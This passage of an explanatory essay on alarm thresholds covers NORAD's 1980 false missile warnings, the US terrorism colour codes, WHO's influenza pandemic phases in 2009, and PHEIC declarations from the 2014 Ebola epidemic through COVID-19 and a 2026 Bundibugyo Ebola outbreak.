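By then officers at every post believed the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and followed no pattern that an attack would produce. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference triggered prescribed responses, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

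NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On June 6 the fault came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A software change meant to catch the error had failed. The GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the incident as a fifth threat assessment conference in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), but the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the incident stayed below that level.

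The fault was in the equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to the other posts, so more sensors feeding the same equipment would not have helped. The other posts could spot the error because they also received some data directly from satellites and radars. Cross-checking works only if the second source bypasses the failed part.

### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data at each step. They also defended SAC's decision to start the engines, because bombers had only minutes to escape an attack and the engines could easily be shut down again. Launching an attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

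GAO said in its audit that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 it told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It blamed faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. It also found that NORAD had been required to use standard military computers that did not meet its needs, and that eight contractors reported to four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The senators suspected that slow purchasing rules had delayed better equipment, but GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the alarms.

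According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials took too much comfort from the outcome. Officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false alarms, or if relations had been worse. Hart and Goldwater worried that the same officers might not have recognized a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

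NORAD gave its test messages a different format and added a screen showing what it was sending out. SAC changed its rule to require its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The cross-check now came before even the first, reversible step, which left the bombers a little less time to escape.

### The terrorism colour codes

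In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System, a national terrorism alert system. It had five levels: green for a low risk of attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The attorney general set the level at first, and the secretary of homeland security took over in 2003.

Under Bush's directive, the official setting the alert level was to consider how credible, specific and imminent a threat was, whether other information supported it, and how bad the consequences might be. The directive gave no thresholds. Since much of the intelligence was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a change was justified, and some suspected political motives. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that cabinet colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just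 before the 2004 presidential election, and that he had wondered about their motives. The colleagues denied any political purpose.

Federal agencies had to prepare protective measures for each colour, while states, cities and companies could choose their own. Officials gave the public little specific guidance, and at both yellow and orange they mostly told people to be vigilant and carry on with their lives. In February 2003 they were more specific, suggesting duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical attack, and shoppers rushed to buy them.

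The national level began at yellow, never fell to blue or green, and rose to orange five times, for about three months in total. After January 2004 it stayed at yellow until the system ended in 2011. Officials used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. They kept air travel in general at orange from that month on.

An official who lowered the level shortly before an attack would have taken the blame, while leaving it at yellow had no downside for that official. The public lost out, because yellow was in force on about 97% of days and travellers could learn almost nothing from it about a particular day. They had no separate instructions for yellow anyway. DEFCON 4 was also the normal level at SAC for years, but crews there knew exactly what would change at DEFCON 3.

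In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, appointed a task force to review the system. It reported in September that the public had little confidence in the colours, although the system had worked better for governments and businesses, which could tie their own plans to it. Members disagreed about whether to keep the colours, but they recommended cutting the five levels to three and making "guarded" the normal level.

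Napolitano went further and abolished the standing level. Under the National Terrorism Advisory System, which began in April 2011, the department issues an alert only when it has information about a credible threat. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert is supposed to explain the threat and what people should do, and it expires on a stated date unless the department extends it. Officials therefore now need a reason to keep a warning in force, rather than a reason to lower it.

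The new threshold was so high that by December 2015 the department had never issued an alert, even though terrorists had bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013. It then added a lower tier, the bulletin, for general trends that did not amount to a specific threat. Bulletins also had expiry dates, but for the next three years the department issued a new one almost every time one expired.

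## WHO pandemic phases and the 2009 swine flu declaration

Unlike the terrorism colours, the World Health Organization's (WHO) influenza pandemic phases had published thresholds, but these were based only on how far a virus had spread. In 2009 WHO declared the top phase for a virus that caused mild illness in most patients. Critics accused it of raising a false alarm, and some suspected it had done so to benefit drug companies.

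An influenza pandemic occurs when a new influenza virus, to which few people are immune, spreads around the world. Pandemics vary in severity. The 1918–19 pandemic killed an estimated 20 to 50 million people, while those of 1957 and 1968 killed one to four million each. WHO first published a pandemic plan with phases in 1999 and revised it in 2005 and 2009.

### The six phases

Under WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009), the director-general set the phase for the whole world. In setting it, WHO used its six administrative regions, which include Europe and the Americas.

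| Phase | Evidence that moved the level | Main action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No animal influenza virus known to have infected people | All countries write and rehearse plans |
| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | As in phase 1 |
| 3 | Scattered cases or small clusters, without sustained spread between people | As in phase 1 |
| 4 | Verified spread between people that can sustain outbreaks in a community | The affected country tries to contain the virus, and others get ready |
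| 5 | Sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries of one region | Affected countries carry out their pandemic plans, and others prepare for imminent outbreaks |
| 6 | Such outbreaks in at least one country of another region too | As in phase 5 |

None of these thresholds depended on how ill the virus made people. WHO planned to assess severity separately, as mild, intermediate or severe. It advised caution in linking a global assessment to national measures because countries would differ in how badly the virus affected them and how well they could cope.

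WHO had good reasons for keeping severity out of the phases. A laboratory can confirm within days that a virus has reached another country, but estimating a reliable death rate takes much longer. The United States had a five-category severity index that used measures such as the share of patients who die. WHO considered a similar index in 2008 but decided that a predetermined one would not work across such different countries.

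In the cost-loss rule, spread affects p, the probability that a country will face the virus, while severity affects B, the loss that precautions could prevent. By phase 6, p is close to 1 for almost every country, so whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile depends mainly on B, which the phase did not indicate.

### From April to June 2009

In mid-April 2009, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a new influenza virus in two children in California, both of whom recovered. On April 23, laboratories in the United States and Canada matched it to samples from Mexico. By the next day, Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. These details come from WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician.

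WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, took advice from an emergency committee of outside experts, who met by telephone on April 25. They agreed that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern, a legal alert separate from the phases, but recommended staying at phase 3. WHO put the new version of the phases on its website the same day.

Chan raised the level to phase 4 on April 27. The main action for that phase was to contain the virus at its source, but the virus had already spread too widely, and WHO announced that containment was not feasible. On April 29, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries, she moved to phase 5 after consulting only the committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur.

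The last step, to phase 6, took six weeks. On May 11 WHO reported that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause very mild illness in otherwise healthy people. A week later Japan had 129 confirmed cases, and Spain and Britain had more than 100 each. Chan still waited for undeniable evidence of sustained community spread in several regions. On June 9, with 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries, her deputy for health security, Keiji Fukuda, told reporters that phase 6 would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. Chan declared phase 6 on June 11, on the committee's unanimous advice, and described the pandemic as moderate. She ended phase 6 on August 10, 2010.

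### What the declaration set off

WHO's guidance prescribed nothing new for countries at phase 6, but many governments had built their plans around the phases. WHO's review committee cites a check of 119 national plans that found 68% followed the phases in the 2005 version. Some countries used the phases as operational triggers and acted before they had any cases.

Most planners had also prepared for a different virus, H5N1 avian influenza, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. The 2009 virus, a type of H1N1, spread easily, and the vast majority of patients did not need hospital treatment. Plans for slowing a deadly virus at its source were therefore poorly suited to it. Only 8% of countries had tested their plans in an exercise.

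WHO's declaration of phase 6 also activated some of the advance-purchase agreements that wealthy governments had signed to reserve vaccine doses. They had signed these agreements because influenza vaccine takes months to make and factories could supply only a fraction of the world's population. Buying in advance saved a government from having to negotiate when every other government wanted the same doses. But phase 6 was defined by geographic spread, so declaring it could commit a government to a large purchase even if the virus turned out to be mild.

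WHO had kept its own vaccine work separate from the phases. Its guidance called for deciding independently of any phase change when to switch factories to pandemic vaccine, because production takes so long. The first candidate virus for making the vaccine was ready on May 27, two weeks before WHO declared phase 6.

The first vaccine doses arrived in late September 2009 and were initially scarce. By the time supplies grew, public interest had faded in some countries. Trials had also shown that most people needed only one dose, but governments had planned for two. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people. It cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010), described France and Britain as trying to get out of contracts and selling surplus vaccine abroad. It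 cited an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that vaccines had earned drug companies $7 billion to $10 billion.

Poorer countries, by contrast, had to wait for donated vaccine, which became available only in late February 2010, after long negotiations over liability and other terms. WHO eventually delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries.

### How deadly the virus was

By August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. That is a severe undercount, since most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012, researchers led by the CDC used a model to estimate that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. At the time, WHO usually put seasonal influenza deaths at 250,000 to 500,000 a year, so the total may have been no higher than in an ordinary year.

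But the victims were much younger. In the United States, 87% of those who died were under 65. Compared with a typical influenza season, the risk of death was seven times as high for children and 12 times as high for working-age adults. A count of deaths alone therefore understates the harm.

Early evidence had suggested a more severe pandemic. Among 899 patients in Mexican hospitals up to June 1, 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Hospital figures can exaggerate the danger of a new disease, because people with mild illness often don't seek care and aren't counted. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. According to the review committee, the midpoint of that range was about five times the later estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12,000 deaths.

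### The case against WHO

The criticism combined four claims:

1. WHO removed severity from its description of a pandemic shortly before declaring one, which allowed a mild virus to qualify.
2. Some of its advisers had financial ties to drug companies that WHO had not disclosed.
3. WHO kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret, so outsiders could not check their interests.
4. The declaration activated contracts that were worth a great deal to vaccine manufacturers.

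Some critics concluded that commercial interests had influenced the declaration.

Good evidence supported much of this. Until May 4, 2009, a WHO web page described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO deleted the phrase that day, five weeks before it declared phase 6, without noting the change on the page. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation by the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from their guidance. According to AFP's *WHO slammed for handling of flu pandemic* (2010), the experts who prepared WHO's 2004 guidelines on antiviral drugs had received consulting fees from the two main manufacturers, Roche and GlaxoSmithKline.

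The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, also investigated. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report to the Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE), Flynn (2010) called the handling alarming and some of its consequences "particularly troubling". PACE endorsed the report's conclusions on June 24. In its announcement, PACE (2010) cited "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic's seriousness, and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear.

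But the four claims show at most that companies had a motive and perhaps an opportunity to influence WHO, not that anyone changed the decision. By June the virus was spreading in communities in several regions, so an adviser with no financial interests who applied the published thresholds would also have recommended phase 6.

### WHO's reply and the Fineberg review

*WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010) quotes a June 2010 letter in which Chan wrote, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." Accusations that WHO was rushing to phase 6 for the industry's benefit had begun in July 2009, but WHO did not respond until December.

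Fineberg's committee had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It also noted that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to activate contracts. The committee operated independently, but Chan had proposed the review and WHO staff wrote briefing notes for it. A review of this kind cannot rule out influence that left no record, but the accusation needed evidence and nobody produced any.

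The committee concluded that WHO could reasonably say it had not changed its definition of a pandemic. That seems generous, because severity had become less important over a decade. Under the 1999 plan, WHO would declare a pandemic when a virus had spread between countries and serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. The 2005 plan listed severity among the factors that might help distinguish phases 3, 4 and 5, and only the 2009 plan clearly separated it from the phases. But WHO had worked on the 2009 plan for 17 months, starting in November 2007, so it did not rewrite the thresholds to fit the new virus.

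The review committee was more critical of how WHO had handled its advisers. Five members of the emergency committee and one adviser to it had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO judged none serious enough to exclude anyone, and published the names and interests only when the pandemic ended. It had meant to protect members from outside pressure, but the secrecy made people suspect it had something to hide. The review committee also criticized WHO for consulting only part of the emergency committee about phase 5, and for stopping regular press conferences after phase 6, when people most needed an explanation of the level.

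Other criticisms were that the scale was needlessly complex, with more phases than distinct responses, and that WHO lacked a consistent and understandable measure of severity. Officials used words such as "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for a patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic.

### Was it a false alarm?

The Phase 6 declaration was correct by the phase's own definition, which concerned geographic spread. By August 2010, more than 214 countries and territories had reported confirmed cases.

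Most people had reason to take the phase 6 declaration as a statement about danger. Phase 6 was the top of the scale, governments had prepared for it with a far deadlier virus in mind, and WHO's website had associated pandemics with enormous numbers of deaths. As a statement about danger, the declaration was a false alarm, because the harm was much smaller than phase 6 implied. Fukuda's explanation two days earlier was clear, but it followed years of messages that had encouraged people to read the phases as levels of danger.

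Governments had to order vaccine by the middle of 2009, when the virus's severity was still very uncertain. Adding severity to the threshold would have meant waiting for firm figures and getting the vaccine even later, which would have been dangerous if the virus had been as deadly as the one in 1918. Buying the vaccine was therefore a defensible precaution, even though some doses went unused. Tying large orders to a phase that did not measure severity was harder to defend. Contracts could instead have reserved factory capacity at phase 6 and let governments confirm or reduce their orders as evidence accumulated.

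### The phases after 2009

Fineberg's committee suggested cutting the scale to three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic. It wanted to keep defining a pandemic by spread alone. It also wanted countries to measure severity separately in every influenza season, so that they would have a tested method and figures for comparison when a new virus appeared.

WHO adopted much of this in 2013, attributing the revision to experience in 2009 and to the committee's suggestions (WHO 2013). The new scale has four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition, when the global risk falls. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* describes the phases as a global account of how a pandemic emerges and spreads, not linked to national action. Each country is supposed to assess its own risk, prepare for several scenarios and scale its response to the severity it finds. WHO kept the four phases in its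 2017 guidance and published a method for assessing severity the same year. The method separately assesses how easily a virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how heavily it burdens health services and society.

A mild pandemic is now less likely to set off measures meant for a deadly one. But when the global phase prescribes no action, governments that have not set their own triggers must decide what to do during the emergency, which an alert system is largely meant to prevent.

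## WHO emergency declarations for Ebola and COVID-19

Besides the influenza phases, WHO has a formal alarm for any disease, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Its basis in international law is the International Health Regulations, which apply to almost every country. WHO's member states rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The director-general declared the first PHEIC, for swine flu, in April 2009 and seven more by the end of 2024. Until 2025 the alarm had only one level.

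### From a local outbreak to a declaration

The process normally starts in the country where an outbreak occurs. Its health officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, using four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

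If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. WHO can also learn of an outbreak from press reports and other unofficial sources. It then asks the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

The threshold for a PHEIC is higher and vaguer. The regulations define it as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. They set no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. Since a risk of spread is enough, the director-general can declare a PHEIC before the disease has crossed a border.

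The director-general first consults the government concerned. If the two agree that there is a PHEIC, the director-general asks an emergency committee what WHO should recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. The director-general picks the committee's members from a roster of outside experts, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. That country can put its case to the committee but cannot ask it to postpone the meeting.

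The director-general makes the final decision and has almost complete discretion. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC for mpox although committee members had opposed it by nine to six.

After declaring an emergency, the director-general must issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers and isolating patients. These are not binding, and they lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. A country that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot penalize it. A PHEIC therefore requires far less than a General Emergency at an American nuclear plant, and its effect depends mostly on whether governments and donors choose to respond.

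### The price of reporting an outbreak

Governments that report an outbreak can face travel restrictions within days. On November 24, 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, which its scientists had identified quickly. Britain announced a ban on flights the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

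In terms of the cost-loss rule, the reporting country bears much of C, in cancelled flights, lost tourism and refused exports. Much of B, the harm that an early warning prevents, would have fallen on other countries. A government that considers only its own interests will therefore wait for stronger evidence than the rest of the world would want. It may also hope the outbreak dies out unreported, in which case it would lose nothing by staying silent.

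The regulations are meant to reduce this cost by limiting travel and trade restrictions to what is necessary. They also make concealment less attractive, because WHO may hear about the outbreak anyway. But they do not compensate a country for reporting promptly. When member states renegotiated the regulations after COVID-19, proposals to limit extra travel measures mostly failed. The director-general gained only a role in helping countries settle disputes over such measures.

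WHO's own staff feel some of the same pressure. They need the affected government's permission and help to work in the country, which gives them a reason to avoid angering it.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013, when a young boy died in a village in Guinea. Nobody identified the disease until March 2014. The counts below are those available at the time and include suspected cases.

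| Date in 2014 | Event | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 23 | WHO publishes Guinea's notification | 49 | 29 |
| March 31 | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) calls the outbreak unprecedented | 122 in Guinea | 80 in Guinea |
| June 23 | MSF says the epidemic is out of control | About 600 | More than 330 |
| August 8 | WHO declares a PHEIC | 1,711 | 932 |

On April 1 a WHO spokesman responded to MSF's first warning by saying that the outbreak was still relatively small. It had fewer cases than the 2000 outbreak in Uganda, which reached 425, but MSF was worried about how widely the cases were scattered. By late June the epidemic was the largest Ebola outbreak on record and had spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, but Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, did not convene an emergency committee until August 6. By then an infected traveller had flown to Lagos, Nigeria's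 largest city. Chan declared a PHEIC on August 8, 138 days after WHO published the notification.

In March 2015 the Associated Press reported, based on internal WHO emails and documents, that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June 2014. They worried that it might anger the affected governments, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. One memo to Chan warned that governments might see even calling a committee as a "hostile act" and cooperate less.

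None of these concerns is part of the definition of a PHEIC, but some were realistic. After the declaration, many countries imposed travel restrictions that WHO had advised against, and airlines cancelled flights that aid workers needed. Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, told the Associated Press that the alarm had led people to think about keeping travellers out when WHO wanted them to send staff and money.

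WHO's governing body commissioned a review by a panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. In July 2015 the panel reported "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the Ebola emergency, and concluded that WHO lacked both the capacity and the culture to run a full emergency response. It also criticized governments, nearly a quarter of which had gone beyond WHO's advice on travel and other measures. The panel suggested insurance payments to offset the economic damage of reporting an outbreak, and an intermediate level of alarm that WHO could use earlier.

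An earlier declaration would not have been enough by itself. The largest offers of help came in mid-September, more than five weeks after the declaration, when the United States promised 3,000 troops and the UN Security Council called the epidemic a threat to international peace. By then there were over 5,000 cases. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,300. Declaring in June would have saved many lives if it had brought help two months sooner, but the slow response to the August declaration is a reason to doubt that it would have.

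### The refusals over Congo

The next large Ebola epidemic began in August 2018 in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO responded much faster on the ground this time, but its emergency committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018 and again in April and June 2019. By the June meeting, infected people had carried the disease into Uganda. The acting chair said the committee saw nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because neighbouring countries might close their borders.

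Tedros declared a PHEIC on July 17, 2019, on the committee's advice, after a case in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda. By then there had been about 2,500 cases and nearly 1,700 deaths. A week later the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. The declaration may not have caused the World Bank's decision, but the funding is at least some evidence that there had been something to gain from declaring a PHEIC.

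Weighing the likely effects of an alarm before raising it is sensible, and the cost-loss rule requires it. But the published definition covers only the event, so when the committee also considered how other governments would react, it applied an unwritten threshold that outsiders could not check. Withholding an alarm because governments may overreact also leaves them with less warning of the disease.

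### COVID-19 from January to March 2020

On December 31, 2019, WHO staff saw a public notice from health authorities in Wuhan, China, about pneumonia cases of unknown cause. WHO asked China for verification on January 1 and received a reply on January 3.

The emergency committee met on January 22, 2020, two days after China had confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. China had reported 557 cases, and a few travellers had carried the virus abroad. The members were split almost evenly. Tedros asked them to meet again the next day, but they remained divided. Some thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC because of its "restrictive and binary nature". All agreed that the situation was urgent, but WHO had no formal alert level for expressing this. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate one.

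Tedros could have declared a PHEIC without a majority, as he later did for mpox, but he waited until January 30, when he declared one with the committee's support. By then there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, 14 times as many as at the first meeting, partly because of better testing. Fewer than 100 were outside China, spread over 18 countries.

WHO advised all countries to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, and advised against restricting travel or trade. Many governments restricted travel from China but did little to build up testing or hospital supplies. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed this period at the request of WHO's member states, called February 2020 a "lost month" in its 2021 report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*.

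On March 11 Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal force, because it was not a category in the regulations and the influenza phases did not cover coronaviruses. WHO had issued its highest formal alert six weeks earlier, but the reaction to the word "pandemic" was much stronger. Within two weeks the United States had declared a national emergency, and Spain, France, Britain and India had ordered lockdowns.

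The word "pandemic" probably contributed, since the public understood it and few people outside public health had heard of a PHEIC. But its effect is hard to separate from that of the epidemic itself. By March 11 there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and Italy had locked down two days earlier as its hospitals filled.

The Independent Panel judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by January 22, so WHO could have declared one eight days sooner. With infections doubling every few days, eight more days of testing and contact tracing could have made a great difference. But most governments waited through February even after the declaration, which made an earlier warning much less valuable. The panel noted that the places that did well had acted early on incomplete evidence, and several of them, such as Taiwan, had begun before WHO's declaration.

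### A new level above the PHEIC

These experiences suggested adding a level below the PHEIC, to warn countries earlier, and giving the word "pandemic" a legal meaning. WHO's member states made only the second change, in amendments adopted on June 1, 2024.

An "early action alert" was rejected for events that fell short of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) but needed WHO's recommendations. It would have let countries start cheap precautions sooner, and it might have ended the deadlock over COVID-19 in January 2020. But governments might also have restricted travel as soon as WHO issued an alert, and affected countries would then have resisted alerts as well. Committees might have settled on an alert as a compromise when they should have declared a PHEIC. Its usefulness would have depended on attaching definite actions to it, such as checking hospital supplies or releasing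 initial funds.

The new level is the *pandemic emergency*, in force since September 19, 2025. It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
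4. It requires rapid, fair and stronger international coordination that involves the whole of government and society.

The second and third conditions add severity, which WHO had left out of phase 6 in 2009. A mild virus that spread everywhere would not qualify unless it threatened to overwhelm hospitals and disrupt daily life. The repeated phrase about high risk lets the director-general act on a forecast, although forecasting these outcomes early in an outbreak takes considerable judgment.

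The regulations attach hardly any extra duties to the higher level, since most of their provisions on advice, assistance and access to vaccines apply equally to an ordinary PHEIC. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, goes further. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But the treaty depends on an annex about sharing virus samples and the benefits from them. In late May 2026, Joanne Liu, a member of the Independent Panel, was still urging governments to set a date for finishing the annex (*Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu*, 2026).

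Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments, although seven of them said they needed their parliaments' approval before accepting them. The United States was among the other four. For any country whose rejection stands, a "pandemic emergency" is not a legal category.

### Bundibugyo Ebola, May 2026

The first outbreak to test the new rules began in Ituri province in north-eastern Congo. On May 5, 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola on May 15. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Also on May 15, Uganda confirmed the virus in a man who had travelled from Congo and died in Kampala.

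The first patient known at that time, a health worker in the city of Bunia, had fallen ill on April 24, according to WHO (2026). Genetic evidence later suggested that the virus had been circulating since mid-February, three months before anyone identified it.

The wrong test caused part of the delay. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples for Ebola and all were negative, but its equipment was designed for the more common Zaire species and could not detect Bundibugyo. Samples then had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, and according to Liu some arrived at the wrong temperature.

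Anderson (2026), reporting for Health Policy Watch, describes the other obstacles. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the area, so health workers had little reason to suspect Ebola. Fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people, including health workers. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late". Tedros answered that WHO supports a country's surveillance but does not replace it, which is how the regulations divide the duties. He also declined to blame American funding cuts, saying that laboratories had used the wrong kind of test rather than run out of tests.

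Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda and declared a PHEIC early on May 17, two days after the virus was identified. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons. Congo had only eight confirmed cases but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples tested in Kinshasa were positive, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other. Both facts suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. The virus had already crossed a border, and the countries needed outside help to find and control it.

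| Outbreak | WHO first publishes or learns of it | PHEIC | Days between | Cases reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 | 1,711 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | August 1, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 | About 2,500 |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 | About 7,800 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | May 5, 2026 (confirmed May 15) | May 17, 2026 | 12 (2 from confirmation) | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

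Tedros told reporters that this was the first time a director-general had declared a PHEIC before convening the emergency committee, in remarks published by WHO (2026). He relied on the part of the regulations that applies when the affected governments agree. Another paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things a director-general must consider, so it was debatable whether he could declare the emergency first. The committee met on May 19 and agreed with him. A committee that meets after a public declaration is a weaker check, because disagreeing would embarrass WHO and confuse governments. But a deadly virus was already in two countries and both governments were in favour, so saving a few days was probably worth weakening the check.

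Tedros and the committee also agreed that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. WHO put the risk at high for the region and low for the world. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), which gives the temporary recommendations of May 22, rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and for every country bordering either of them, and low elsewhere. It listed separate measures for each group of countries. For example, Congo was to trace every contact and monitor them for 21 days, while distant countries were to inform travellers and identify laboratories that could test for the virus. These ratings supply some of the gradation that the formal alarm lacks and, unlike a global level, can differ from place to place.

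On May 17, WHO asked countries not to close their borders, because closures push people towards informal crossings where nobody checks them. The United States nevertheless barred citizens of Congo and Uganda from entering.

### What followed the early alarm

On May 28, eleven days after the declaration, Liu counted 1,077 suspected cases. Health workers were reaching only 21% of the contacts they had identified, and a treatment centre had burned down, sending dozens of patients back into the community. She praised Tedros for not waiting, but said the outbreak was still raging despite the faster alarm.

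The emergency committee met again on August 18. On its advice, Tedros kept the PHEIC in force and again found no pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO (2026) reported 5,815 confirmed cases and 2,788 deaths by August 26. All the cases were in Congo except for 20 in Uganda, which had stopped its outbreak, and one in France. The epidemic was a catastrophe for Congo, but it had not spread widely within several countries. The first condition for a pandemic emergency requires such spread or a high risk of it.

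This epidemic grew faster than the one in West Africa even though WHO declared an emergency far sooner. It had more than 5,800 confirmed cases 103 days after laboratory confirmation, whereas West Africa had 1,711 cases, including suspected ones, after 138 days. War, the lack of a vaccine and three months of undetected spread evidently mattered more than the date of the declaration. It is unknown how much worse the epidemic would have been if the declaration had come later.

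Money for the Ebola response arrived unevenly. The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) examined a funding tracker run by WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. By August 23, donors had pledged $1.3 billion and paid out $333 million, against a plan that needed $518 million by the end of November. Research and access to medical products had received $80 million, more than the plan called for, while clinical care had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed. The tracker was incomplete and left out more than $512 million that the United States said it was giving. Still, people in the field repeatedly complained that health workers were not being paid.

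The response achieved more in research and in neighbouring countries. Trials of two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo had begun by early August, less than three months after the declaration. Between May and late August, WHO followed up 76 signals of possible Ebola in 23 countries and territories, six of which were real. Missing a case is far more harmful than checking a false alarm, so a false alarm rate of 92% is acceptable at that stage. Contact tracing in Congo had also improved, and teams were seeing 82% of listed contacts each day.

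By November the virus had reached Kenya and Nigeria. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that neither country had found new cases since early that month, and both had started the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over. In Congo, 452 of the 720 most recent deaths happened outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were still finding many patients too late.

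The committee met for a third time on November 17, and Tedros extended the PHEIC the next day. Congo was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week, and WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care since the outbreak began, according to Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026). New recommendations issued on November 25 called for faster trials of vaccines and treatments and more intensive work in areas where transmission was rising, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). By then Congo had recorded more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic ever.

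## Prompt corrective action for weak banks in the United States

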